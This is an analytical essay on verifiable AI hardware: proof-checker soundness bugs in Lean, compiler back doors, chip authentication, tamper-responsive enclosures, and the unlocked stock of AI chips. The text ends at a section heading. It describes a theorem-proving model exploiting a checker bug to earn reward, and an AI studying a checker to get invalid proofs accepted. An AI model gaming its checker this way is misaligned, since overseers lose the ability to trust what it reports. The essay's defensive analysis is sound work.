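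Ramana Kumar used a soundness bug in Lean's kernel to get Lean to accept an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the proof. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

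AI will probably find more of these errors. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw that the company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 could mark a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. This time the mistake was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel.

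An AI might also exploit an error without being asked to look for one. Companies can train a model to prove theorems by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof, and a model that found a soundness bug by chance would get the same reward for using it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a public bet between two people about this. One of them suspects it may already have happened, since it is unclear whether OpenAI set out to find all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers.

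A weakness in Tegmark and Omohundro's division of labour is that forbidding an AI to write the checker doesn't stop it from studying the checker. An AI that is good at finding valid proofs may also be good at finding invalid ones that the checker accepts. But a small checker that rarely changes contains a limited number of errors, and people could also use AI to search it thoroughly for them before any chip relies on it.

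### Smaller kernels, and more than one

A natural remedy is to put less into the kernel. After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He admitted that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

The Lean bug, which involved nested inductive types, is a good example for his side. Values of an inductive type are built in steps, as a list grows item by item. A nested inductive type contains itself inside another type, like a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 moved the translation into the kernel to make it faster. During translation, the kernel dropped certain unused parameters before checking them, and Kumar hid an invalid expression in one.

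A chip could probably use the slower method, since it needs to check each program only once. But a tiny kernel still leaves the risk from the axioms, the compiler and the processor, and it tends to need longer proofs because each step does less.

Another remedy is to run several checkers on the same proof. A June presentation (Lean, 2026) lists four proof-checking kernels: the original in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and Carneiro's Lean4Lean in Lean itself. A public website compares independent kernels, and any disagreement between them points to a bug in at least one.

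Using two checkers works very well against accidents. If each lets through one honest mistake in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one in a million will get past both. But an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and then write one proof that exploits both. If each bug takes a month to find, defeating both checkers takes about two months, only twice as long as defeating one.

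Kumar did almost exactly this. According to Lean's notes of 28 July (Lean, 2026), nanoda does not have the bug in Lean's kernel. His proof got past nanoda through an unrelated bug, which somebody else had reported and nanoda's developers had only just fixed. Anyone with the latest version of nanoda was safe from that trick, which suggests that a second checker is worth having but needs prompt updates.

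### Checkers with proofs of their own

People can also prove that a checker is correct. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean proofs, in Lean itself so that he could prove theorems about it. It is fast enough to be practical. On one laptop processor, it checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for Lean's original kernel.

The attempt at a proof has exposed a soundness bug in the original kernel, which stored a count of an expression's unfilled variables in a field of fixed size. If the count was too large, the kernel printed an error message and continued with a count of zero. In one variant of the bug, wrapping a variable in 2^24 (about 17 million) layers of a function that changes nothing would make the kernel ignore the variable and treat two different levels of types as equal. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to include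 such an expression. Carneiro found the bug because he couldn't prove a theorem that should have been true.

His proof covers the main body of the checker, but some parts are unfinished, including inductive types, where Kumar's bug was. A partial proof may therefore leave out the most complicated code, where errors are most likely.

Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light. A proof about its machine code shows that any theorem Candle produces follows from HOL Light's axioms and rules, so nobody has to trust a compiler. But the proof assumes that the processor behaves like a mathematical model of it, and another proof assistant, HOL4, checked the proof. Anyone who doubts Candle must therefore also consider whether HOL4 is sound.

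### Compilers that add a back door

Most checkers have no proof about their machine code, so people have to trust the compiler that produced it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this is dangerous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source code. Every compiler descended from the altered one still adds the password to the login program, even though its source code is clean.

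The same trick would work on a proof checker. The compiler could recognise the checker's source code and add an instruction to accept any file that contains a certain number. People could read the 300 lines for years without finding anything wrong.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. It uses the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and a second compiler T of unrelated origin. It assumes that A was made by compiling S with an earlier copy of A.

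1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's, because T translates differently, but B should behave as S describes.
2. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

Suppose a compiler was built from its source code by an earlier copy of itself. To test it for a hidden back door, a second, trusted compiler translates the same clean source, and the resulting program then compiles that source again. If the original compiler and its earlier copy have no back door, the final result is identical to the original, because programs built from the same source produce the same output from the same input. If the original contains a back door, the two differ, because the trusted compiler didn't add one. The compilers must produce the same output every time, which may require leaving out details such as the date. In his 2009 dissertation,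 David A. Wheeler applied the test to several compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used.

A compiler used to test another compiler for a back door need not be perfect, but it must translate the other compiler's source code correctly. An attacker who knew which compiler the testers would use could try to put the same back door into it, so it helps to repeat the test with several. A successful test shows only that the tested compiler matches its source code, so this kind of test would not reveal a soundness bug in the source of a proof checker.

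### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Each remedy replaces one thing that people have to trust with another. A proof that a checker is correct needs a second checker, and the proof that the second is correct needs a third. Ending the chain would be easier if a checker could certify itself.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the most complete form of self-verification, in which a proof system proves its own consistency. Let F be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can list. The claim that F is consistent can be written as the arithmetic statement that no proof in F ends with 0 = 1. If F is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, then F cannot prove this statement.

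Even without Gödel's theorem, a system's proof of its own consistency would provide little assurance. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the false statement that it is consistent, so such a proof can't distinguish a consistent system from an inconsistent one.

People can verify a proof checker despite Gödel's theorem. The claim "whenever this program accepts a file, the file contains a valid proof in F" concerns only whether the program follows F's rules, and F may well be able to prove it. The theorem prevents F, if it is consistent, from proving that those rules never lead to a contradiction.

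People can prove that further claim from stronger assumptions. Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC plus certain axioms about inaccessible cardinals is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Lean 4 has since added features that his proof doesn't cover. Proofs about a chip could use much weaker assumptions. The proof about the 100-cell array needs only elementary arithmetic, which ZFC proves is consistent, and hardly anyone seriously doubts that it is.

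For a practical checker, programming errors are a much bigger worry than Gödel's theorems. Lean's postmortem describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not the theory. Rocq's inconsistent library of sets shows that axioms sometimes conflict too, but people found and repaired that conflict.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how a checker can be updated. An old checker can safely approve a new one if somebody proves that the new one accepts only statements the old system could already prove. The theorem prover Milawa uses this method to build a series of increasingly powerful checkers, each of which verifies the next. The method fails if the new checker adds axioms strong enough to prove the old system consistent. Because the new system contains all the old axioms, an old system that proved the new one consistent would also prove its own consistency, which the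 theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. Somebody outside the system has to decide whether to accept the new axioms.

People also have to decide whether the description of the processor matches the real chip, which they can establish only by testing and inspection.

### Who approves the checker

Officials already make such decisions for some software. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and developers can submit proofs written in Rocq (formerly Coq) as part of their evidence. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set conditions for this in *Requirements on the use of Coq in the context of Common Criteria*. The agency identifies the kernel as the part that evaluators have to trust, explains how to configure the software so that the kernel stays consistent, and asks developers to write proofs that people can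 read and review. Software does most of the checking, but a public body still decides which proof checker to accept and on what terms.

Someone would have to make similar decisions about the checker, the axioms and the description of the processor before locked chips were manufactured. The chipmaker would also have to decide whether these components could be changed later. Putting the checker in permanent memory would prevent both later tampering and repairs. Lean needed three releases in three weeks to fix its soundness bugs, and an AI chip may stay in use for years. If the chip accepts updates, someone could use them to install a back door.

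Tegmark and Omohundro would govern updates with provable meta-contracts, which might specify a voting procedure. A useful rule for repairs, which should only make the checker stricter, would be for the chip to require a proof that the new version accepts nothing the old one would have rejected. Such an update might block legitimate programs, but it couldn't let in new dangerous ones. However, the old checker would have to verify this proof, and an attacker who knew about its bug could exploit it to get a false proof accepted. People would therefore still have to review and sign the repair.

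Repairs to a flawed proof checker would have to reach every chip quickly, because once a repair is public, anyone can study it to learn how to attack the chips that don't have it yet. The old checker may already have accepted a bad proof, so each chip should check its approved programs again. If a program that runs a hospital or a power grid fails the new check, somebody has to decide whether to shut it down immediately or allow time for a new proof.

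Who should hold these powers is a political question, but a voting procedure alone doesn't make anyone answerable for the result. If a bad proof gets through, its author may be an AI, and the checker will have run as written. That leaves only the people who approved the checker, the axioms or the latest update to hold responsible, and a law requiring locked chips would have to identify them.

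## Whether the chip is what its design says

Officials who approve a proof checker approve a design, but a data centre contains thousands of physical chips, and nobody can tell by looking at a chip whether it matches that design. Andrew Dickson, who objects that proofs concern models and not the world, also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists this objection as a lack of "portability". Defenders of the approach answer that cryptography could authenticate the machine and hardware like flexHEG could tie it to the proof.

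### Tying a proof to a machine

The authentication might work like this:

1. Somebody proves that a design obeys the safety rule and publishes a hash of the design.
2. A factory makes a chip from the design and gives it a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the chip with this key has the design with that hash.
4. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number, together with a hash of its firmware, and the inspector compares the reply with the certificate and the approved firmware.

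A flexHEG enclosure would protect the chip from then on. If somebody opened the enclosure to alter the chip, its circuits would erase the secret key, and the chip could no longer give a valid reply.

This answers part of Dickson's question well, because an inspector could check thousands of chips a day without visiting them. But a valid reply shows only that something has the secret key. The claim that the chip's circuits match the design still depends on the certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for its own work. For example, an outsider can't use the certificates that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool relies on to confirm what is inside a GPU, because Nvidia keeps its designs secret.

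The firmware hash has a similar weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, points out that the firmware reports on itself, so malicious firmware might report the approved hash. This is another case of Ken Thompson's compiler problem. To rule it out, somebody may have to use a microscope to examine the memory that holds the chip's first instructions. Cryptography therefore reduces the number of inspections, but somebody still has to establish that the factory made the right chip.

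### From design software to the data centre

A hardware Trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a circuit. On a locked chip, it might make the checker accept a program without a valid proof. Several companies handle an AI chip before it is used, and each has an opportunity to make such a change.

Tampering could begin in the design software. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language. Software translates this description into a list of components and connections, and then into a layout, the exact shapes that the factory will print on each layer of the chip. A corrupted program could add something during either translation. One check is to repeat the translation on software from a different supplier, but the work for one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once, and the results may differ even if neither program has been corrupted. Another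 check is to reconstruct the circuit from the finished layout, as companies already do when they investigate faulty chips or suspect a competitor of copying.

Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and a block could contain a function that the buyer doesn't know about. Reviewers can look for hidden functions if the seller discloses the design, and some security functions are available as open-source blocks that anyone can read. However, Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source block could be a decoy, present on the chip exactly as published while other circuits control what the chip runs. Inspectors would have to examine the block and trace its connections to the rest of the chip.

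The layout then goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The foundry could add or alter circuits in every chip or in certain batches. Customers can watch the manufacturing, use a foundry they trust, or compare finished chips with the layout. Designers can also make a layout harder to tamper with. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines two such methods: logic locking, which makes a circuit depend on a secret key, and layout hardening, which leaves an attacker less room to insert anything.

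Packaging is the next step, when a company joins the chip to its memory and seals them together. Somebody could substitute or add a part at this stage. If a separate company installs the flexHEG processor, somebody could also divert chips before they reach that company. Petrie and Aarne note that this would be harder if the processor were part of the main chip, because the foundry would print both together. Otherwise, the companies would have to count chips at each stage and open a random sample of the finished packages.

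A thief could replace or tamper with chips during shipping. On arrival, the buyer can inspect the seals and authenticate each chip. Sensors inside an enclosure would help only if they had power during the journey, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying it continuously.

After installation, the chip's owner controls the building, the power supply and everything connected to the chip. Most chip security protects the owner from other people, but here the owner is the likely attacker and has years to work in private. The owner might, for example, connect locked chips to chips without the lock. To prevent this, each chip could exchange data only with neighbours that have a valid certificate. Cameras and surprise inspections could detect more direct interference.

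The hardest case is when the inspectors don't trust the designer. Showing that the chip matches its design is then not enough, because the design itself may contain a back door. The designer might also keep copies of the secret keys, sign malicious firmware or understate how fast the chip is. Baker and colleagues think these problems may all be solvable, but the solutions would require the designer to disclose much more than chip companies normally do.

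### Comparing real chips with their design files

The most direct check is to look at the circuits. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested this on four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean finer features.

The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one team made 40 small changes to the design files instead, creating the kind of mismatches a Trojan would cause. The other team, which didn't know where the changes were, photographed the chips with a scanning electron microscope. It then used software to compare each standard cell, one of the small circuits from which designers assemble a chip, with the corresponding place in the file.

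The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one for every 3,000 cells.

This is encouraging for chips of that kind, but AI chips are much harder to check. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres. If a chip had a billion standard cells and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, people would have to examine more than 300,000 suspicious places. The misses on the chip with the smallest features also suggest that the detection rate might fall, although one study of four chips isn't enough to tell by how much.

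Baker and colleagues would therefore scan only certain parts, such as the block that handles security. This seems practical if the block is small and separate, as the flexHEG processor is meant to be. It would also save time. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which a laboratory has to strip away to see what is underneath. The laboratory could work faster by stripping several copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and photographing them all at once, but it would need more equipment and more chips.

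This process leaves a chip permanently unusable, so inspectors can examine only a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and somebody has altered 1 per cent of them. If inspectors choose 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one altered chip. If somebody has altered only ten chips, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

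How much this matters depends on what the chips are used for. Ten altered chips couldn't train a frontier model, so random sampling is a good defence against large-scale secret training. But ten chips could run a moderately sized model that has already been trained, and one might be enough to steal a key that other chips rely on.

The microscope can't reveal a back door that is already in the design file. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and following the majority. One corrupt processor then couldn't approve a forbidden job or block a permitted one. Two could, so this works only if the manufacturers don't collude.

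### Enclosures, sensors and erased keys

Inspections show what a chip was like when it left the factory. A secure enclosure, which might surround a single chip, a server or a whole rack, is meant to keep it that way.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has opened it, but doesn't stop anybody from doing so. A tamper-resistant one makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers, and a tamper-proof one would defeat all of them. A tamper-respondent enclosure takes action when its sensors detect an attack.

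One type of sensor uses a mesh of fine wires in the enclosure's walls, and cutting or moving a wire changes the mesh's electrical properties. Another sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in how they reflect. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. All of them need a battery, since otherwise an attacker could disable them by unplugging the machine.

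The usual response to tampering is zeroisation, which means erasing secret keys. Some commercial security modules already do this. It works well when the aim is to protect a secret, because the thief gets a box that no longer contains it.

Erasing a locked chip's secret key helps only if the chip can't run without it, because the owner may not care about the key and may just want a fast processor without the lock. Engineers could arrange this by encrypting the chip's firmware with the key. But Petrie and Aarne argue that a state might need to obtain the firmware only once to use it on all its chips, and that a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

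They therefore consider ways to permanently disable the chip. The enclosure could damage it with a surge of stored electricity or irreversibly change connections inside it. A more experimental idea is a thin layer on the chip that burns when the sensors trigger it. The surge would be the easiest to add to existing designs, while the means of changing the connections would have to be built into the chip from the start.

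Some enclosures could do without a battery while the machine is off. A circuit called a physically unclonable function can turn the tiny differences between one enclosure's walls and another's into a key. The key doesn't exist until the circuit measures the walls, and damage to the walls changes the key. Measuring may take several seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the circuit with active sensors when the machine is on.

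Nobody has tested these protections extensively on AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other devices that use very little power, whereas one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. That heat has to pass through the same walls that keep attackers out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or using liquid to carry the heat to the wall.

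Repairs are another problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If technicians can't open an enclosure without destroying what is inside, the operator needs plenty of spares. Larger enclosures are easier to design and can contain those spares, but an attacker who defeats one gets every chip in it.

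False alarms could also be costly. If each chip's sensors triggered by mistake only once in 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would still have about 1,000 false alarms a year. Destroying a $30,000 chip each time would cost $30 million a year, not counting the interrupted work. Erasing a key that the manufacturer could replace after an inspection would cost much less, but it would protect less well against an owner who had found a way to do without the key.

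A mechanism that can disable a chip is also a potential weapon. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state could hide a back door in a flexHEG system and use it to sabotage another country's AI chips. The chips might all stop on a certain date or at a signal, or they might make small, unpredictable errors that delay research for months before anybody finds the cause. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

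Designers could reduce this danger by letting only the sensors inside an enclosure trigger its destruction, but then the same mechanism couldn't serve as a remote kill switch. For remote shutdowns, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve each one. This protects against one party abusing the switch, but not against a hidden flaw that lets somebody bypass the approval.

### How far to trust present chips

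Baker and colleagues asked whether security features built into AI chips could withstand a state determined to hide what it was doing. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and concluded that the features in current and next-generation chips "appear unlikely to be robust". They gave six reasons, and Petrie and Aarne's proposals at least partly answer each.

| Problem | Why it matters | What flexHEG could do |
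|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated security features from leading companies | Hire experts to attack the design before anyone relies on it |
| Poor security practices | Chipmakers rarely ask the best outside laboratories to attack their products | Use a small, separate processor with a public design |
| Speed competes with security | Protection can slow a chip down or delay its release | Move the checks to another processor, which must still keep up with the data |
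| Untrusted suppliers | The designer or foundry may be working for the other side | Scan random chips and compare processors from different makers |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Put the chip in a secure enclosure and inspect it |
| Flaws that can't be repaired | Updates can fix some firmware but not the circuits | Replace an added part instead of the whole AI chip |

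The track record is probably the most worrying of these. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel module for protecting secret keys. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD use to protect data and verify firmware. Apple's record is better. People used to remove its restrictions from iPhones routinely, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones whose owners hadn't updated the software for years.

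The incentives to find flaws before attackers did were weak when Baker and colleagues wrote. Nvidia did not pay outsiders to report them, and companies that did rarely offered more than $100,000, roughly the price of three H100 chips, even for the most serious flaws. A data centre's owner would gain far more by getting around the lock on the whole facility.

A flaw in the circuits themselves could be extremely expensive to fix. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, by one estimate. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. A cost that large gives everyone involved a strong reason to play down a flaw or tolerate it.

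Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful, but mainly about hardware that doesn't exist yet. They note that IBM and Private Machines sell security modules with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly defeated the current models, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM one. Even so, they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate how much it would cost to do this for each additional chip.

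That cost may decide whether the lock is useful. Suppose an attacker has to open each enclosure separately, at $10,000 each. Unlocking 100,000 chips would then cost $1 billion, a third of what the chips cost at $30,000 each. This would be a serious obstacle for most companies but not for some states. If the attacker found a flaw in the firmware that all the chips share, unlocking each further chip could cost almost nothing.

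It also matters whether the attacker is afraid of getting caught. A company that secretly broke the lock would need every employee involved to keep quiet. This is difficult but possible, as Volkswagen showed when dozens of its employees helped its cars cheat in emissions tests. A state could keep a larger operation secret. A state that had openly abandoned its commitments could put thousands of specialists to work without hiding anything, so a tamper-evident seal would be no use. Only an enclosure that reliably disabled the chip would help then, and nobody has yet shown that this kind works on AI hardware.

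Defending chips may have become harder in 2026. AI-assisted searches like those that found errors in Lean's proof checker could find flaws in chip firmware faster than people assumed in 2025, and attackers can keep searching, with better models each year, for as long as a chip is in use.

Baker and colleagues don't rule out that existing features are secure enough, but they would rather not depend on them. They see advantages in separate devices that monitor the AI chips from outside. Engineers could make these devices simpler, buy them from trusted suppliers and attach them to chips already in use. FlexHEG partly follows this approach, especially in the version that replaces a server's network controller. But an outside device captures less of what the chip is doing. A device between servers would miss the traffic between chips in the same server, and tapping the links between individual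 chips would be very difficult.

Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and planned to spend another $2 million to $10 million on hardware-enabled mechanisms in general, which might not cover even the development project Petrie and Aarne propose. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres, one of the smaller parts of the work, would take 2 to 10 person-years. They left enclosures that could resist an openly hostile state for a possible separate project, and thought governments with access to secret research might be better able to judge whether such enclosures were feasible.

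Petrie and Aarne aim only to make cheating not worthwhile for most attackers, which seems much more realistic than making it physically impossible, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to do. Even for this, they rely on random inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Within one country, inspectors would need a legal right to enter data centres and take chips away, and the owners would need a reason to fear what the inspectors might find.

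## Computers without the lock, and guarding what AI acts through

Locking new chips does not affect the chips people already own. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a malicious user could not use an open-source AGI for a forbidden purpose, because the hardware it has to run on would not allow it. But a user with an older chip could run it on that instead. No AI chip in use in late 2026 checks proofs, so when the first locked chips went on sale, every other AI chip would be an alternative.

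### The chips already sold

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100, so a Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. The number of physical chips would matter more to anyone who had to find and replace them. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times article from July 2026 that puts the number of physical chips in data centres at about 20 million.

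The stock of AI computing power is growing quickly, though the rate depends on the period and on what one counts. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) counts only new sales, and finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The latest comparison, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), finds that total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The 4.6 in its title is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory.

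Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Those five owners are easy to find, but the other 29 per cent came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI was using. The five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's total, so a lock that only they accepted would probably miss most of the stock. These figures leave out gaming cards, which some people use for AI.

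Old chips will not disappear soon. Epoch AI thinks a data-centre chip typically lasts three to six years, though its *AI Chip Sales* notes that people disagree about the exact figure. If the chips' ages were evenly spread, owners would retire between a sixth and a third of them each year, but the share is lower for now because most are less than two years old.

Chip failures do little to change this. Even if every interruption in Meta's training run for Llama 3 had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of only about 20 per cent a year, and many of the interruptions had other causes. Owners also retire chips mostly for economic reasons, and the price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent in 2026, which gives them a reason to keep old chips running. A company that does retire its chips may sell them to somebody who can keep using them.

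### Updating old chips or replacing them

A firmware update could add some of the lock's functions to chips already in use. On chips with secure boot, the maker normally approves the firmware, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to an outside inspector by revoking the old signing key. The new firmware could require a licence or keep a signed record of the chip's work. It might also check short proofs, although nobody has built firmware that does this.

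The lock depends on the owner installing the update. Someone who wants an unlocked chip can keep it offline, where it will keep working with its old firmware. An update can't change the chip's permanent memory. The security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed also wanted a separate part of the chip that handles only security. Nvidia's leading AI chips instead use a processor that handles other tasks too, and changing that would require new chips.

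Engineers could also add protections outside the chips, such as putting a whole server of old chips inside a tamper-proof box that blocks forbidden work, or attaching power meters and devices that copy the traffic between servers. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make undeclared work easier to hide. To see all the traffic between individual chips, engineers would have to redesign the parts that carry it, which chipmakers often build into the same package as the chip.

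All this suits a large data centre whose owner cooperates better than it suits a gaming card in somebody's bedroom. Omohundro observes that data centres have guards and fences to keep attackers away from the hardware, and that a device is much harder to secure when the attacker owns it.

Replacing the chips would be more thorough, but Baker and colleagues' figure of $120 billion covers only 4 million H100s. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold a total of 4 million chips from the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, replacing 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $500 billion. Newer chips deliver more computing power for the money, which would lower the cost, but servers and installation would add to it.

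Tegmark and Omohundro accept that provably safe infrastructure might be very expensive, and ask how much it is worth to ensure human survival: "$1 trillion? $50 trillion?" The world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023. The $500 billion for replacing the chips is about half of what companies were on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Replacing them would remove only one source of danger, so the cost should be compared with the value of survival multiplied by the reduction in risk. If survival is worth $50 trillion, spending $500 billion makes sense if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point. If survival is worth $1 trillion, it would have to lower the risk by at least 50 points.

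Manufacturing capacity may be a bigger obstacle than money. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, which means chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would reach about 33 million, and replacing the stock from the end of 2025 would take 60 per cent of them. Nobody could expand during the seven months or so that this would take. AI companies are already paying more each month for scarce chips and would strongly resist such a delay.

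### How old chips gain in usefulness

Suppose that governments leave the old chips alone, require a lock on every new one and wait. The unlocked chips gradually wear out, but developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation. If owners retire a share r of the unlocked chips each year, and better methods let each remaining chip do a times as much, the useful power of the unlocked stock changes each year by

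(1 − r) × a.

If r is 0.2 and a is 3, the unlocked stock becomes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as powerful each year, even though a fifth of it disappears. The table shows the arithmetic for a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, assuming that the total stock, locked and unlocked, grows by a factor of 2.6 each year.

| Years after the lock | Unlocked chips left (H100-equivalents) | Share of all AI computing power | Work they can do, measured in H100s using today's methods |
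|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 100% | 20 million |
| 1 | 16 million | 31% | 48 million |
| 2 | 12.8 million | 9% | 115 million |
| 3 | 10.2 million | 3% | 276 million |
| 4 | 8.2 million | 0.9% | 664 million |

After four years the unlocked chips make up less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power, but they can do 33 times as much work as at the start. The shrinking share is reassuring if the worry is that an unlocked AI will outcompete the locked ones. But if some fixed amount of work is enough to design a virus, the share is irrelevant, because the unlocked chips could do that work more easily each year.

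The answer depends heavily on a. In a 2024 study that Baker and colleagues cite, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That puts a at about 2.8, but it could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3.

| Share retired each year | Four-year growth if a = 1.8 | If a = 3 | If a = 5.3 |
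|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 5 times | 39 times | 380 times |
| One fifth | 4 times | 33 times | 323 times |
| One third | 2 times | 16 times | 156 times |

The unlocked stock gains power in every case. To keep its power constant when a is 3, two thirds of the unlocked chips would have to be removed every year. Even at the lowest estimate of a, the figure would be 44 per cent, far more than ordinary wear would remove.

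Old chips may not get the full benefit, however. Developers design their methods for the newest hardware, which has more memory, faster connections and circuits for less precise arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, by Epoch AI's model, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, can do as much work running AI agents as eight H200s, which are one generation older. Its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. The eightfold figure is a calculation, and in a test with one large open model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed. Still, an agent that has to keep a very long text in memory will run poorly on an old chip, whatever software it uses.

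Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, which need many chips with fast links between them and so can't be done on a scattered collection of second-hand chips. Companies may also keep their best methods secret. So *a* is probably lower for the unlocked stock than for the industry as a whole, but retiring a fifth of the chips each year would outweigh the improvements only if *a* were below 1.25, which seems unlikely.

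Delay makes a larger difference than any of this. The figure of 20 million H100-equivalents is already out of date. If locked chips became universal three years later and the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year until then, the unlocked stock would start at about 350 million. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, which would make that number somewhat smaller.

Baker and colleagues conclude from the same trend that people can only delay the spread of a particular capability. They think controls on computing should aim to give people time to understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. They add that governments could gain more time by limiting how many AI chips companies make, but that this would have serious drawbacks.

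### Open models and home computers

An unlocked chip is dangerous only if its owner has a capable model to run on it. Such models are easy to get, because anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best, and in 2025 the gap was a matter of months. That year, a single gaming graphics card could run models roughly as good as the world's best had been about a year earlier.

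Omohundro sees small models as the hardest to regulate. Developers can "distil" a large model by training a small one to imitate it, and the small model can be good enough to use on a phone. He mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for a small model that keeps the ability to reason but looks up facts in a database. Such a model might not need a data centre.

Better methods also let the same hardware handle larger models. If a is 3, work that needs a server with eight chips today will need only one chip in a little under two years. A government could require locks on new gaming cards too, but then it would be regulating a product that millions of people buy to play games, and the cards they already own would still work without them. A single card can't train a frontier model, but it can run one that somebody else has trained, which is enough for the kind of misuse that worries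 Tegmark and Omohundro.

### Factories and clusters that nobody has declared

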